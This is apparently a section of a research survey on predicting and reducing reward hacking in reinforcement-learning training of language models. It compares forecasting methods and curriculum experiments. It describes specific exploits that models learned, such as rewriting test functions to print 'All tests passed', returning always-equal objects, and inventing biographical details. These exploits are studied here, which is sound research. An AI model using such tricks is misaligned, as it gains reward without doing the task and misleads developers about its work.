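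A sample with no exploits is only weak evidence that training will have none. If 10,000 responses contain no exploits, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), and a LeetCode run of 102,400 rollouts would then contain about 31. To show that the run should contain fewer than one, a developer would need about 300,000 samples without an exploit, three times as many as the run generates. Direct sampling also cannot rank exploits rarer than this because, as *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out, the count is almost always zero whether the probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$.

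*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much small samples miss. The researchers put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied harmfully at least once for 74% of them.

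### From initial rates to growth

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a forecast that uses a behaviour's initial rate and its selective advantage, meaning how much the reward favours responses with the behaviour. The initial rate alone does not determine whether training will make the behaviour more common. The forecast uses the same idea as the replicator equation. Beam's developers measured both quantities after supervised fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, then fitted one constant, the speed of learning, on a single run.

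Across 318 runs, the predicted and actual gains in each component of the reward had a correlation of 0.79. The developers also forecast misbehaviour that their graders could detect, and used the forecasts to design filters and changes to the reward. Their examples are habits of style, such as unnecessary formatting, which are common enough to measure by sampling. The correlation is therefore little evidence about exploits that the initial model almost never produces.

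*CriticHack* (2026) applies a similar method to robots trained with a reward model that scores camera images. The robot can earn a high score while handling the wrong object. To predict whether training will amplify this failure, the researchers take rollouts from the initial policy and give more weight to those that the reward model scores highly. In one stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so swapping two cubes mostly reversed which one it stacked. A forecast from rollouts can account for this bias without anyone having to identify it first.

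However, someone has to choose the strength of the reweighting, and in some of the studies the researchers set it to match the reward gain that training had reached. In those cases the method predicts which failures will grow if training reaches that gain, but not when this will happen.

*PoEM* (2026) approximates the result of training on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards. This could preview the new reward's intended effects with little compute. The paper does not test whether the method predicts rare failures that do not appear in its samples, the case that matters most for exploits.

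### Estimating rates too low to count

Importance sampling requires a second model that produces the rare behaviour more often. Angell and colleagues obtained one by altering the internal activations of safety-trained models to make harmful answers more likely. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

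Liu and colleagues' method does not need the second model. It pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial responses that look most likely to lead to the rare event, and drops some of the others. In a test on a story-writing model, with an event of probability about 1 in 80,000, their best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling. A version that chose partial responses only by how toxic they already were was less efficient than direct sampling. Even with a twofold gain, an exploit this rare would still require hundreds of thousands of samples.

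Both methods estimate probabilities for a fixed model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do the same in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, where they forecast how often rare behaviours will appear across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities during training, so a developer also has to know whether they are rising or falling.

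In 2026, EleutherAI tried to measure that movement for exploits by training GPT-OSS 20B on programming problems with 14 kinds of exploit and saving checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the group estimated how often the model would use kinds of exploit that were not in its training data. The group used supervised fine-tuning, which gave a more predictable learning curve than reinforcement learning and allowed many more experiments.

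The method relies on *reasoning interpolation*, which produces openings for the model's reasoning that are likely to lead to an exploit. The group fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-OSS, the donor, on problems followed by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor then had to reason before answering, it still exploited about 34% of the problems, and its reasoning usually included a plan to do so. The group began the studied model's reasoning with the first few words of the donor's, then let the studied model continue.

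For a single problem, the estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)},$$

where $m$ is the number of attempts, $y_i$ is the opening used in attempt $i$, and $E_i$ is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The probability of the opening is $p(y_i)$ under the model under study and $q(y_i)$ under the donor. Suppose the donor writes a certain opening 1% of the time and the model under study would write it once in a million responses. Each exploit that follows this opening then counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

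A good opening must be one that the model under study is likely to write, and it must lead to exploits. At the first checkpoint, the GPT-OSS donor's five-word openings had an average log-probability of −15.8, or about one in seven million, and 4.1% of them led to an exploit. Openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an average of −28.8, or about one in three trillion, and 0.5% led to an exploit. Openings from a donor in a different model family led to exploits almost as often as the GPT-OSS donor's, but were less probable than both the GPT-OSS donor's and Claude's.

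The group compared its estimates with exploit rates from direct sampling:

| Checkpoint (training step) | Importance sampling | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They were also unstable, falling a thousandfold between steps 6 and 15 while the actual rate rose. The estimates above 100%, which are impossible for a probability, are a sign of how much a few heavily weighted attempts can dominate the average.

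Underestimates are the dangerous error here. At the rate estimated for the first checkpoint, a run of 102,400 rollouts would contain 0.0003 exploits on average, so a developer would conclude that the exploit was too rare to matter. At the rate from direct sampling, the same run would contain about 30.

### A perfect ranking on an easy test

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the first two or three estimates for each kind of exploit and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10%, which it did in six of 16 cases. The group measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen case that exceeded 10% had a steeper slope than a randomly chosen case that did not. This was 0.90 by about step 5 and 1.00 by about step 14. Using Claude's openings instead gave 0.27 and 0.52. Measuring the probability of a sample exploit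 directly after the problem gave 0.50 and 0.45, no better than guessing.

The group considers this test too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on ordinary data or on other material without these exploits. Only 12 of the 60 positive-negative pairs compare two kinds of exploit within the model trained to exploit. The other 48 mostly test whether the method can tell that model from the controls. A developer monitoring one reinforcement-learning run has the harder task of predicting which of that run's exploits will spread.

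### Why accidental exploits defeat the method

The estimates were too low because the donor's openings contained reasoning about how to cheat, while the model's earliest exploits seemed to arise by accident from ordinary reasoning. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind actual exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass", and found none in 75% of the exploits at step 6 and 62.5% at step 15. By step 44, only 16.7% lacked such words, but in half of the exploits, which were common by then, the plan still did not appear until about 41% of the way through the reasoning.

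For example, suppose a model openly plans to cheat once in 100 million responses. In the rest, it reasons normally, but 3 in 10,000 of those responses still end in an exploit. If the donor nearly always writes openings that contain a plan to cheat, the estimate will be about 1 in 100 million, even though the true rate is 3 in 10,000.

In theory the estimate is still right on average. If the donor writes a normal opening once in 10,000 attempts, any exploit that follows it has a weight of about 10,000. But such an exploit occurs only about once in 33 million attempts, so a realistic sample will almost never include one.

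The method did better on four complicated kinds of exploit that the model did not use before step 25. At that step, the method estimated their rate at 0.081%, compared with 0.099% from direct sampling. These exploits may require deliberate planning, in which case the donor's openings would resemble how the model actually arrives at them. The numbers are too noisy to be sure, and estimates for all kinds of exploit had begun to improve by then.

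In reinforcement learning, an accidental exploit earns the same reward as a planned one. A forecast that counts only planned exploits can therefore miss the ones that training reinforces first.

### Questioning the model during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) look for knowledge that a model acquires before it starts to exploit the scoring. They call this knowledge PRIME and divide it into three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the scoring will accept it, and identifying a way to pass without solving the task.

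Their main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit early in a way that counts as success, or add a configuration file that changes how the tests run. A separate, complete set of tests measured whether the solutions were correct.

PRIME was measured by showing each checkpoint the same set of problems and finished solutions, without the test results, and asking it one question for each of the three parts. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The overall PRIME score is the share of known exploits for which the checkpoint scored at least 4 on all three questions.

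The three parts appeared in order. With a threshold of 0.25 for each, the model could judge correctness by about step 27, predict acceptance by step 47 and identify exploits by step 103. Exploitation reached a sustained 25% of responses at about step 164. This 25% threshold for onset is lower than the 50% that Deng and colleagues used, so the lead times are not comparable with theirs.

The overall score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before onset. Onset came sooner after higher scores. It followed a score of 0.55 within about 20 steps, but took more than 60 steps from a score of 0.15.

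A warning is useful only if it says more than the current exploit rate. Beigi and colleagues therefore grouped 200 checkpoints from before onset by both measures and recorded the exploit rate 20 steps later:

| Current exploit rate | Low PRIME score | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5–15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15–30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A model with a high score that rarely exploited at first later exploited more than a model with a low score that was already exploiting 15–30% of the time. A developer who tracked only the exploit rate would have misjudged which model was more likely to exploit later.

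The PRIME score measures whether the model understands an exploit, not whether it will use one. Beigi and colleagues switched one model to the complete tests at about step 180, when its exploit rate was 40%. The rate fell to 3%, but the score stayed around 0.73. When they restored the incomplete tests, the exploit rate rose back to 25% within 22 steps. The forecasts therefore hold only while training still rewards exploits.

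The method has to run during training and needs a collection of known exploits to ask about. The 40-step lead also depends on a threshold that Beigi and colleagues chose to describe their results, though nearby thresholds gave the same order of events. They could detect the three parts slightly earlier from the model's internal activations, at steps 22, 43 and 96. But they derived the activation patterns from a checkpoint at step 200, after exploitation had taken over, so a developer could not use them for the first run of a new model.

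### Simulating the training run

Deng and colleagues' SimHack simulator forecasts onset, the point at which half of all rollouts contain exploits, before the target run begins. It uses a few runs of a small model to learn how behaviour spreads, then simulates training for a larger model or a different recipe (the choice of initial model, order of problems, number of rollouts and learning rate).

SimHack does not represent the model's parameters. For each problem $i$, it tracks only the probabilities of three kinds of response: correct ($C$), exploit ($H$) and everything else ($O$). Deng and colleagues estimate the starting probabilities by sampling the initial model 1,024 times per problem, then convert them to log-odds relative to the third kind:

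$$z_{i,C} = \log\frac{p_{i,C}}{p_{i,O}}, \qquad z_{i,H} = \log\frac{p_{i,H}}{p_{i,O}}.$$

Training adds an offset $\Delta$ to each, which starts at zero. At any later step, the probability of an exploit is

$$P_i(H) = \frac{e^{z_{i,H}+\Delta_{i,H}}}{1 + e^{z_{i,C}+\Delta_{i,C}} + e^{z_{i,H}+\Delta_{i,H}}}.$$

Suppose a model solves a problem correctly 20% of the time and uses an exploit 0.1% of the time. If training raises only the exploit's offset, an offset of 4 brings the exploit rate to 5% and an offset of 7 brings it to 52%. As in the two-strategy model, a steady rise in the exploit's log-odds looks like a sudden jump in how often the model uses it.

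Each simulated training step has four parts:

1. Select the problems that the recipe schedules for this step.
2. Draw the planned number of rollouts for each problem from its current probabilities.
3. Calculate each rollout's GRPO advantage.
4. Update the offsets for every problem, including those not in the batch.

Leaving out a term that smooths changes over several steps, the update for behaviour $k$ (correct or exploit) on problem $i$ is

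$$\Delta_{i,k} \leftarrow \Delta_{i,k} + \rho\,(A_{i,k}\,\Delta_{i,k} + b_{i,k}),$$

where $\rho$ follows the learning rate. The coefficient $A_{i,k}$ strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made, while $b_{i,k}$ introduces new ones. Both depend on the rollouts in the batch.

The coefficients also capture how learning spreads from one problem to another. With 992 problems and two behaviours, a separate number for every possible influence would mean almost four million numbers for each coefficient. SimHack instead gives every combination of problem and behaviour a short "sender" vector $u$ and a short "receiver" vector $v$, with separate sets for $A$ and $b$. For $b$, the calculation is

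$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_r a_r\,u_{i_r,c_r}, \qquad b_{i,k} = v_{i,k}\cdot e,$$

where $n$ is the number of rollouts in the batch, $a_r$ is the advantage of rollout $r$, and $i_r$ and $c_r$ are its problem and behaviour. (The formula assumes that every problem has the same number of rollouts, and the sum covers only correct responses and exploits.) If reinforcing an exploit on one problem makes exploits more likely on another, fitting gives the two problems vectors that point in similar directions.

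Deng and colleagues fitted the vectors to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B that used the same recipe, matching the simulated probabilities to the observed share of each behaviour at every step. They then froze the vectors and simulated each new recipe 100 times. Because the rollouts are random, an exploit appears early in some simulations and late in others, so the forecast is a range of onset times.

### How accurate the simulations were

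The main test covered eight recipes for Qwen3-4B, a model almost seven times as large as the one used for fitting. Deng and colleagues ran each recipe ten times. They repeatedly split the ten runs in half, used the median onset of one half as the target, and compared SimHack's forecast of that target with a forecast from the other half. The table gives the average error in median onset.

| Recipe | SimHack | Five real runs |
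|---|---|---|
| Random order, lower learning rate | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random order | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Another random order, as in the fitted runs | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Exploit-prone problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Exploit-prone problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

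SimHack also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for five real runs. The recipe with the lower learning rate contributes little to the result. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on it, probably because most runs never reached onset, and Deng and colleagues record the last step as the onset for such runs. Without this recipe, the average error would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

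A simulation can beat real training here because the median of five runs varies a lot by chance. The target is also a median of five runs, and the difference between two such medians is typically about 1.4 times the error of a forecast equal to the true median. Such a forecast would therefore reduce the average error from 23.5% to about 17%. SimHack's error of 11.3% is even lower, which suggests some luck in a test with eight recipes and ten runs of each.

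SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. A developer who wants to stop training before exploitation takes over cares less about the median onset than about the step by which, say, a fifth of runs have reached onset. Deng and colleagues scored forecasts of this step with a loss that penalises forecasts that are too late four times as heavily as ones that are too early. SimHack had an average loss of 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs, but did worse than the real runs on three of the eight recipes.

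The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. Running each of the eight recipes five times on the larger model would take almost 2,000. The actual reduction in computation is smaller, because SimHack also requires the larger model's starting probabilities. Sampling 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems produces about a million responses, ten times as many as a full training run does. But a developer has to do this only once per initial model, and can then simulate any number of recipes on an ordinary processor. For example, Deng and colleagues used SimHack to choose among problem orders.

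If the exploit rate on a problem is 1 in 100,000, even 1,024 samples will usually contain no exploit. SimHack then replaces the estimated rate of zero with a small positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The forecast for the rarest exploits therefore depends on this assumed minimum and on what happened in the small model's runs.

SimHack also works only on the problems used to fit it, because its vectors are specific to individual problems and a new problem has none. It can forecast an exploit only if the exploit appears in the small model's runs and a program can recognise it, so it would miss any exploit that only the larger model can find. The tests covered two loopholes and two sizes of model from one family.

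### Why the initial exploit rate does not fix onset

All eight recipes in the main test started from the same Qwen3-4B model, so they had the same initial exploit rate. A forecast based only on that rate would predict the same onset for every recipe, but the onsets differed widely. The recipe affects how soon an exploit first appears, how strongly training reinforces it, and which correct solutions compete with it.

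This is consistent with Prime Intellect's planted-keyword experiments, in which more common words usually took over sooner. Those runs used the same settings and differed mainly in the rewarded word. Initial frequency can be a good predictor under those conditions but still predict poorly when the training settings change.

The initial rate also gives no information about the correctness-to-hack leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, but SimHack learns similar effects from its reference runs.

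The onset of exploitation remains somewhat uncertain even when the recipe is fixed. When exploit-prone problems came last, the median onsets of two sets of five identical runs differed by 44.5% on average. Much of the variation comes from chance events during training, so the onset in a single run of this recipe can't be predicted precisely from the initial model.

### Finding the problems that spread exploitation

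SimHack's vectors also indicate which problems are most likely to spread exploitation. Deng and colleagues used the coefficient $b$ to rank each problem by how much reinforcing an exploit on it raises exploitation on the others. A problem can rank highly even if the model rarely exploits it.

In the environment where the model can see some of the tests, the top-ranked problem asks how many ways there are to colour a grid. The model's program returned the correct answers for the three grid sizes in the examples and 0 for every other size. For the second problem, the program returned its input unchanged unless the input was 1. Such tricks take almost no work to adapt to a new problem, which may be why reinforcing them has wide effects.

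The ranking is based on patterns in the training runs and does not prove that these problems cause exploitation elsewhere. For instance, the effects of problems in the same batch could be hard to separate. A developer could test the ranking by removing the top problems, retraining, and checking whether exploitation is delayed more than when the same number of problems is removed at random.

### What each forecast requires

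| Method | When it can forecast | Earlier training runs | What the developer must know about the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Before training | None | How to recognise it |
| Initial rate and selective advantage | Before the target run | One, to set the speed | How to recognise it |
| SimHack | Before the target run | About ten small ones | How to recognise it in the small runs |
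| Reasoning interpolation | After a few checkpoints | None | Examples to train the donor |
| PRIME questions | During training | At least one, to set a threshold | Examples to ask about |

Description-length probes also work before training and need no earlier runs, but they require examples of the cue or exploit in question.

Direct sampling is the only method that gives any information before training starts, and it cannot predict when exploitation will occur. The more precise forecasts all require earlier examples of exploitation, either from a previous run or from a collection, so they are better suited to an environment that a developer uses repeatedly than to a new one.

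Developers can sometimes recognise an exploit without knowing how it works, by looking for responses that pass the training check but fail a stricter one. EleutherAI and Beigi and colleagues both used stricter tests in this way. A developer with a reliable strict check for every rollout could train on it, so forecasting is most valuable where the strict check is too slow or expensive to use throughout training but practical to run on a sample.

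## Easier training problems and their order

Developers can narrow the difficulty gap without changing the loophole by training on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. They often do the opposite. For example, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* used a coding environment with deliberate loopholes and removed every problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try, to make training more efficient.

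### Easier problem sets

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on each of their three LeetCode sets, which had starting solve rates of 20%, 38% and 49%. The 38% set was a random sample of the medium and hard problems, and the 49% set contained the 992 that were easiest for the model. They ran each condition ten times and tested every model on the same problems from the hardest set.

Without monitoring, exploits took over in all ten runs on the hardest set but in only six of ten on the easiest. Exploiting began about 70 steps later on average on the easiest set. The same trends appeared when a monitor penalised suspected exploits during training. The evidence is stronger for the delay (p < 0.001) than for the difference in the number of runs taken over. If difficulty had no effect, the four runs in which exploits did not take over would still all fall in the easiest set about 4% of the time.

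Part of the delay comes from the rule that exploits must outnumber correct answers before a run counts as exploiting. Suppose a share $h$ of responses rig the test function, and a share $s$ of programs would pass the real tests whether or not the response rigs anything. Rigged responses that fail the real tests, the only ones counted as exploits, then make up $h(1-s)$ of responses and untampered correct answers make up $(1-h)s$, so exploits are more numerous once

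$$h > s.$$

At the starting solve rates, a run on the hardest set reaches this threshold when a fifth of responses rig the tests, while a run on the easiest set reaches it at almost half. In the two-strategy model, an exploit that starts at 0.1% therefore takes 2.0 times as long to reach onset on the easiest set as on the hardest. The ratio is 1.6 if onset is defined as half of all rollouts on both sets. The definition has less effect on how many runs are counted as exploiting, as long as exploitation comes to dominate once it spreads.

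Wong and colleagues also checked whether easier problems only delayed exploitation. They continued all ten runs on the easiest set from 400 to 800 steps, and neither the exploit rate nor the solve rate on the test problems changed noticeably. The four clean runs therefore probably didn't miss the exploit by chance. If each stretch of 400 steps had a 60% chance of producing a takeover, all four would stay clean through a second stretch less than 3% of the time.

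The clean runs fit the version of the two-strategy model in which the solve rate rises fast enough to prevent a takeover. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally brings it close to zero by the end of the planned run. If the extra 400 steps continued at that level, they could not have changed much.

All three sets are the same size, so each easy problem replaced a harder one. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the benefit came from adding easy problems and how much from removing hard ones. A developer who needs the model to learn the hard problems would want to know whether adding easy ones helps without removing the hard ones.

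The benefit did not carry over to every environment. In the medical chat environment, Wong and colleagues combined easier questions with a more sensitive monitor and other changes, and each change helped reduce exploitation. They also built an environment where the model writes short biographies of famous people. The reward combines the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing, and the loophole doubles the weight on the number of facts. Without monitoring, the model learned to invent details, and the share of its claims that the checker could confirm fell from 23% to 11%.

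The easier version replaced the 500 hardest of the 1,496 subjects. With a probe of the model's activations as the monitor, the easier subjects made exploitation slightly worse. A likely reason is that reward for honest answers was never scarce in this environment. Almost any biography earns partial credit, and inventing a date earns as much reward for an easy subject as for a hard one.

### Failed exploits, retreat and rebound

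In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested directly whether models exploit loopholes because they earn too little reward from honest solutions. They used LeetCode problems with the same reward and loophole as Wong and colleagues. Their main models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, date from before developers routinely trained models with verifiable rewards, so any exploitation was unlikely to have carried over from earlier reinforcement learning.

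On medium and hard problems, both models went through three phases in all five runs:

1. **Failed exploitation (steps 0–10).** Many responses rewrote the test function from the first step, but the new tests were real checks that the model's own program failed. In one example, Phi's program had to decide whether two strings were one edit apart. Phi's test expected "no" for "abc" and "abdc", which are one edit apart, so the test itself was wrong.
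2. **Retreat (steps 10–25).** The models mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. **Rebound (from about step 25).** The models went back to rewriting the tests, but now the function only printed a message such as "All tests passed". This always worked, and it came to dominate training.

In the first phase, the model often tries an exploit that rarely works. Deng and colleagues count failed attempts, so by their measure a model in this phase would have a high initial exploit rate even though the reward was discouraging these attempts. This could help explain why a higher initial rate does not always lead to an earlier onset.

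Wu and Tang suggest that trying to solve problems honestly in the second phase taught the models what a passing response looks like, which made their later exploits more effective. A simpler possibility is that the models occasionally wrote the print-only version from the start, and it gradually became more common. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

To test the role of honest reward, Wu and Tang first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi kept solving problems honestly and never rebounded, but Llama still did. Llama was the weaker programmer. After training on the harder problems without the loophole, it solved 6.8% of the LeetCode test problems, while Phi solved 15.2%. Whether a problem set is easy enough to prevent the rebound can therefore depend on the model's ability.

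Phi resisted only when trained on the easier problems. After training on the harder ones, it exploited 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the test function, compared with 78.9% for Llama.

They then kept the easier problems but capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256 rollouts. In both models, a lower cap shortened the retreat and made the rebound come earlier. This is better evidence about the mechanism than changing the problem set, because the problems, the initial model and the exploit all stayed the same.

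Besides making honest reward scarce, the cap may discourage attempts to solve the problem. Suppose 100 of the 256 rollouts are correct, spread evenly across problems, and the rest fail. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of about 1.25 and each failure about −0.80, so the two groups balance. If training calculates these advantages first and then discards all but ten correct rollouts, the total becomes 12.5 − 125 ≈ −112, and the update would push against attempts in general. Removing the surplus solutions before calculating the advantages would avoid this.

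Khalifa and colleagues observed a similar pattern in Countdown-Code without imposing a cap. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. The plateau supports the scarcity explanation more than the fall does, because the true reward would fall anyway once exploits replaced correct solutions.

### Which problems supply honest reward

Training on a problem can make honest solving more competitive with shortcuts only if the model sometimes solves the problem and sometimes fails. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, and that most of those 147 contributed almost nothing throughout training.

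At the other extreme, *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) reports that GRPO stalls on problems the model always solves. Such problems protect a run from specification gaming only by taking up space in the batch. The easiest LeetCode set could include problems that Qwen3-4B always solved, while the hardest set excluded them. Some of the 70-step delay may therefore come from fewer informative rollouts per step.

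Rare successes on hard problems can also harm training when no loophole was deliberately planted. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one mathematics problem at a time, with ten problems at each of three difficulty levels. Training on an easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Training on a problem that the model had failed in all eight initial attempts had unpredictable effects. Some of these problems helped, but many reduced accuracy sharply, sometimes below that of the untrained model.

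The rewarded responses to the harmful problems often contained no valid reasoning. For one geometry problem, the model wrote only the answer, 40, and earned the full reward because 40 was correct. GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success, whether it comes from insight, a guess or an exploit.

### Easy problems first

Deng and colleagues compared eight orders of the same pool of training problems for Qwen3-4B. Four were baselines: random, easy problems first, exploit-prone problems first, and exploit-prone problems last. The other four were their own designs, which their training simulator, SimHack, had predicted would delay exploitation.

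In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with the four selected orders than with the baselines, or almost twice as late. The simulated and real onsets across all eight orders had a rank correlation of 0.79. Order can evidently have a large effect even when the problems and the loophole stay the same. However, the improvement over a random order could be smaller, because some baseline orders may speed up exploitation. The paper does not describe how the selected orders arrange the problems, so it offers no general rule for designing an order.

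The selected orders also improved clean accuracy, the share of responses that solve the problem without exploiting it, by 4.7% in relative terms. Deng and colleagues measured this just before onset, as if a developer had stopped training there. Onset came later with the selected orders, so the model had more time to improve, and the gain is not evidence that these orders improve accuracy faster per training step.

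The easy-first order, which sorts problems by the initial model's solve rate, reached onset earlier than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues conclude that moving from easy to hard problems may accelerate exploitation. This seems to conflict with the benefit of easier problem sets, and it is the opposite of what the two-strategy model predicts.

In that model, the log-odds of exploiting after time $t$ are

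$$\log\frac{h_t}{1-h_t} = \log\frac{h_0}{1-h_0} + k\int_0^t \big(r_H - r_S(u)\big)\,du,$$

where $r_S(u)$ is the solve rate on the problems in use at time $u$. Putting easy problems first keeps the payoff gap small early in a pass through the data and makes it large later. By the end of the pass, every order has added the same total.

For example, suppose the model solves half of the problems 40% of the time and never solves the rest. Suppose also that the exploit always works and starts at 0.1% of attempts, and that a full pass through the problems takes $14/k$. The exploit then reaches half of all attempts at $6.9/k$ with the hard problems first, $8.6/k$ in random order and $9.7/k$ with the easy problems first. The ranking is the same under the equation for ordinary gradient ascent, because its growth rate is also the payoff gap multiplied by a function of the current exploit share. Under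 both equations, the exploit never reaches half of all attempts sooner with the easy problems first than in random order.

The experimental result may be weaker than it sounds. Deng and colleagues compared easy-first with seven other orders, four of which they had chosen for their late onset. Easy-first could therefore have an earlier onset than "many" alternatives without having an earlier onset than a random order, which is the comparison that matters here.

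If easy-first is worse than random, the two-strategy model must leave out something important. Deng and colleagues suggest that easy-first concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct solutions are too rare to compete with exploits. But a random order contains the same hard problems, and under easy-first the easy problems should have held the exploit back before the hard ones arrived. They still need to explain why a block of hard problems does more damage than the same problems scattered through training.

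One possible reason is that the model gets less practice on hard problems before the exploit spreads. In a random order, it works on some hard problems from the start and can improve, whereas an easy-first order delays them, and practice on easy problems may not prepare it for them. *POPE* (2026) reports no meaningful transfer from easy to hard problems when training on a mixture of 256 of each. That experiment did not involve a loophole or change the order of problems, so it supports only the point about transfer.

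Easy problems might also teach the model to write its own test function. In the first phase that Wu and Tang describe, the model rewrote the tests, but its program could not pass them. On an easy problem, the program is more likely to pass and earn the full reward, so training reinforces the habit of writing tests. The model would then need only a small change to write tests that check nothing.

An experiment by Wong and colleagues supports part of this account. They removed from training every response that rigged the tests and failed the real ones, but exploitation still took over in four of ten runs. The remaining responses included correct programs submitted with rigged tests, and these responses still earned a reward. They should be more common on easy problems, but nobody has tested whether this happens when training starts with easy problems.

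An easy-first order could also look worse than it is because onset depends on the exploit rate in the current batch. Suppose a model exploits 60% of the time on hard problems and 20% on easy ones. A random batch with equal numbers of each has an exploit rate of about 40%, below the 50% threshold. Under an easy-first order, the same model crosses the threshold as soon as a batch contains only hard problems. Measuring the exploit rate at regular intervals on a fixed sample of problems would remove this effect.

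The name "easy first" may be misleading. Each step uses 16 of the 992 problems, so one pass takes 62 steps and a 400-step run makes about six and a half passes. If every pass repeats the order, the model goes from easy problems to hard ones about six times during training, not once.

The two findings about easy problems are compatible because Wong and colleagues made the problems easier on average over the whole run, whereas an easy-first order leaves the average unchanged and makes the later batches harder than random ones. A developer who wants the model to keep earning reward from intended solutions throughout training would therefore have more reason to mix easy problems into every batch than to use them all at the beginning, though no published experiment compares the two schedules directly.

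### Adapting to the model's current ability

A fixed order also relies on difficulty estimates that go out of date. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) tracked 1,495 school mathematics problems while training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. Of the 270 problems that started at medium difficulty (solve rates between 37.5% and 62.5%), only 56 were still in that range at the end. In a separate run with a fixed easy-to-hard order, the 500 problems due after step 5,500 had a planned solve rate of 40%, but by then the model solved them 56% of the time.

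They compared this fixed order with two methods that re-estimated difficulty during training. One always selected problems of medium difficulty for the current model. The other moved through five bands of increasing difficulty, advancing when progress stalled. The table gives the average test accuracy over three runs.

| Training method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
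| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Always medium difficulty | 64.5% |
| Staged, at the end of the 25–50% band | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates in the 12.5–37.5% band | 64.1% |

Moving on to somewhat harder problems helped, but moving on to even harder ones reversed the gain. Although the differences are small, the staged method was ahead of the other three in every run until its last stage. Li and colleagues reported the best test result from any point in training for those three, which favors them in the comparison.

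These experiments measured accuracy in an environment without a known loophole. Adaptive selection could behave differently when exploits are possible, because it usually estimates difficulty from the reward. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts and exploits it in three others, the measured solve rate is 50%, so the problem appears to be of medium difficulty although the true solve rate is 12.5%. As exploits become more common, problems appear easier, and a staged method would respond by choosing harder ones. A method that discards problems once every rollout earns the reward would stop reinforcing exploits on them, but only after the model had learned to exploit them reliably.

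There is little direct evidence outside programming on how curricula affect exploitation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B on story writing, where repetition can indicate that the model is exploiting an insensitive judge. The repetition score was 11.5 before training, 13.6 after training with an ordinary rubric reward, and 7.5 after training with a curriculum and a reward based on comparisons between pairs of stories. The method changed both the curriculum and the reward, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the curriculum alone.

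### The cost of easier problems

Training on easier problems can leave a model less able to solve hard ones. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) compared GRPO training on subsets of different difficulty and found gaps, often of more than 30 percentage points, in favour of the hardest examples. Models soon solved the easy examples every time and learned nothing more from them, while the hard examples continued to produce both successes and failures.

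Easy problems can also draw training away from hard ones in the same dataset. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that easy problems produce larger gradients, so the model improves faster on them, which hinders its progress on hard ones. Training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on hard problems alone was much slower, but with 128 attempts per problem, the resulting model solved more of the problems that the initial model couldn't. In *POPE*'s mixture, adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones but led to a lower final result than training on the hard ones alone.

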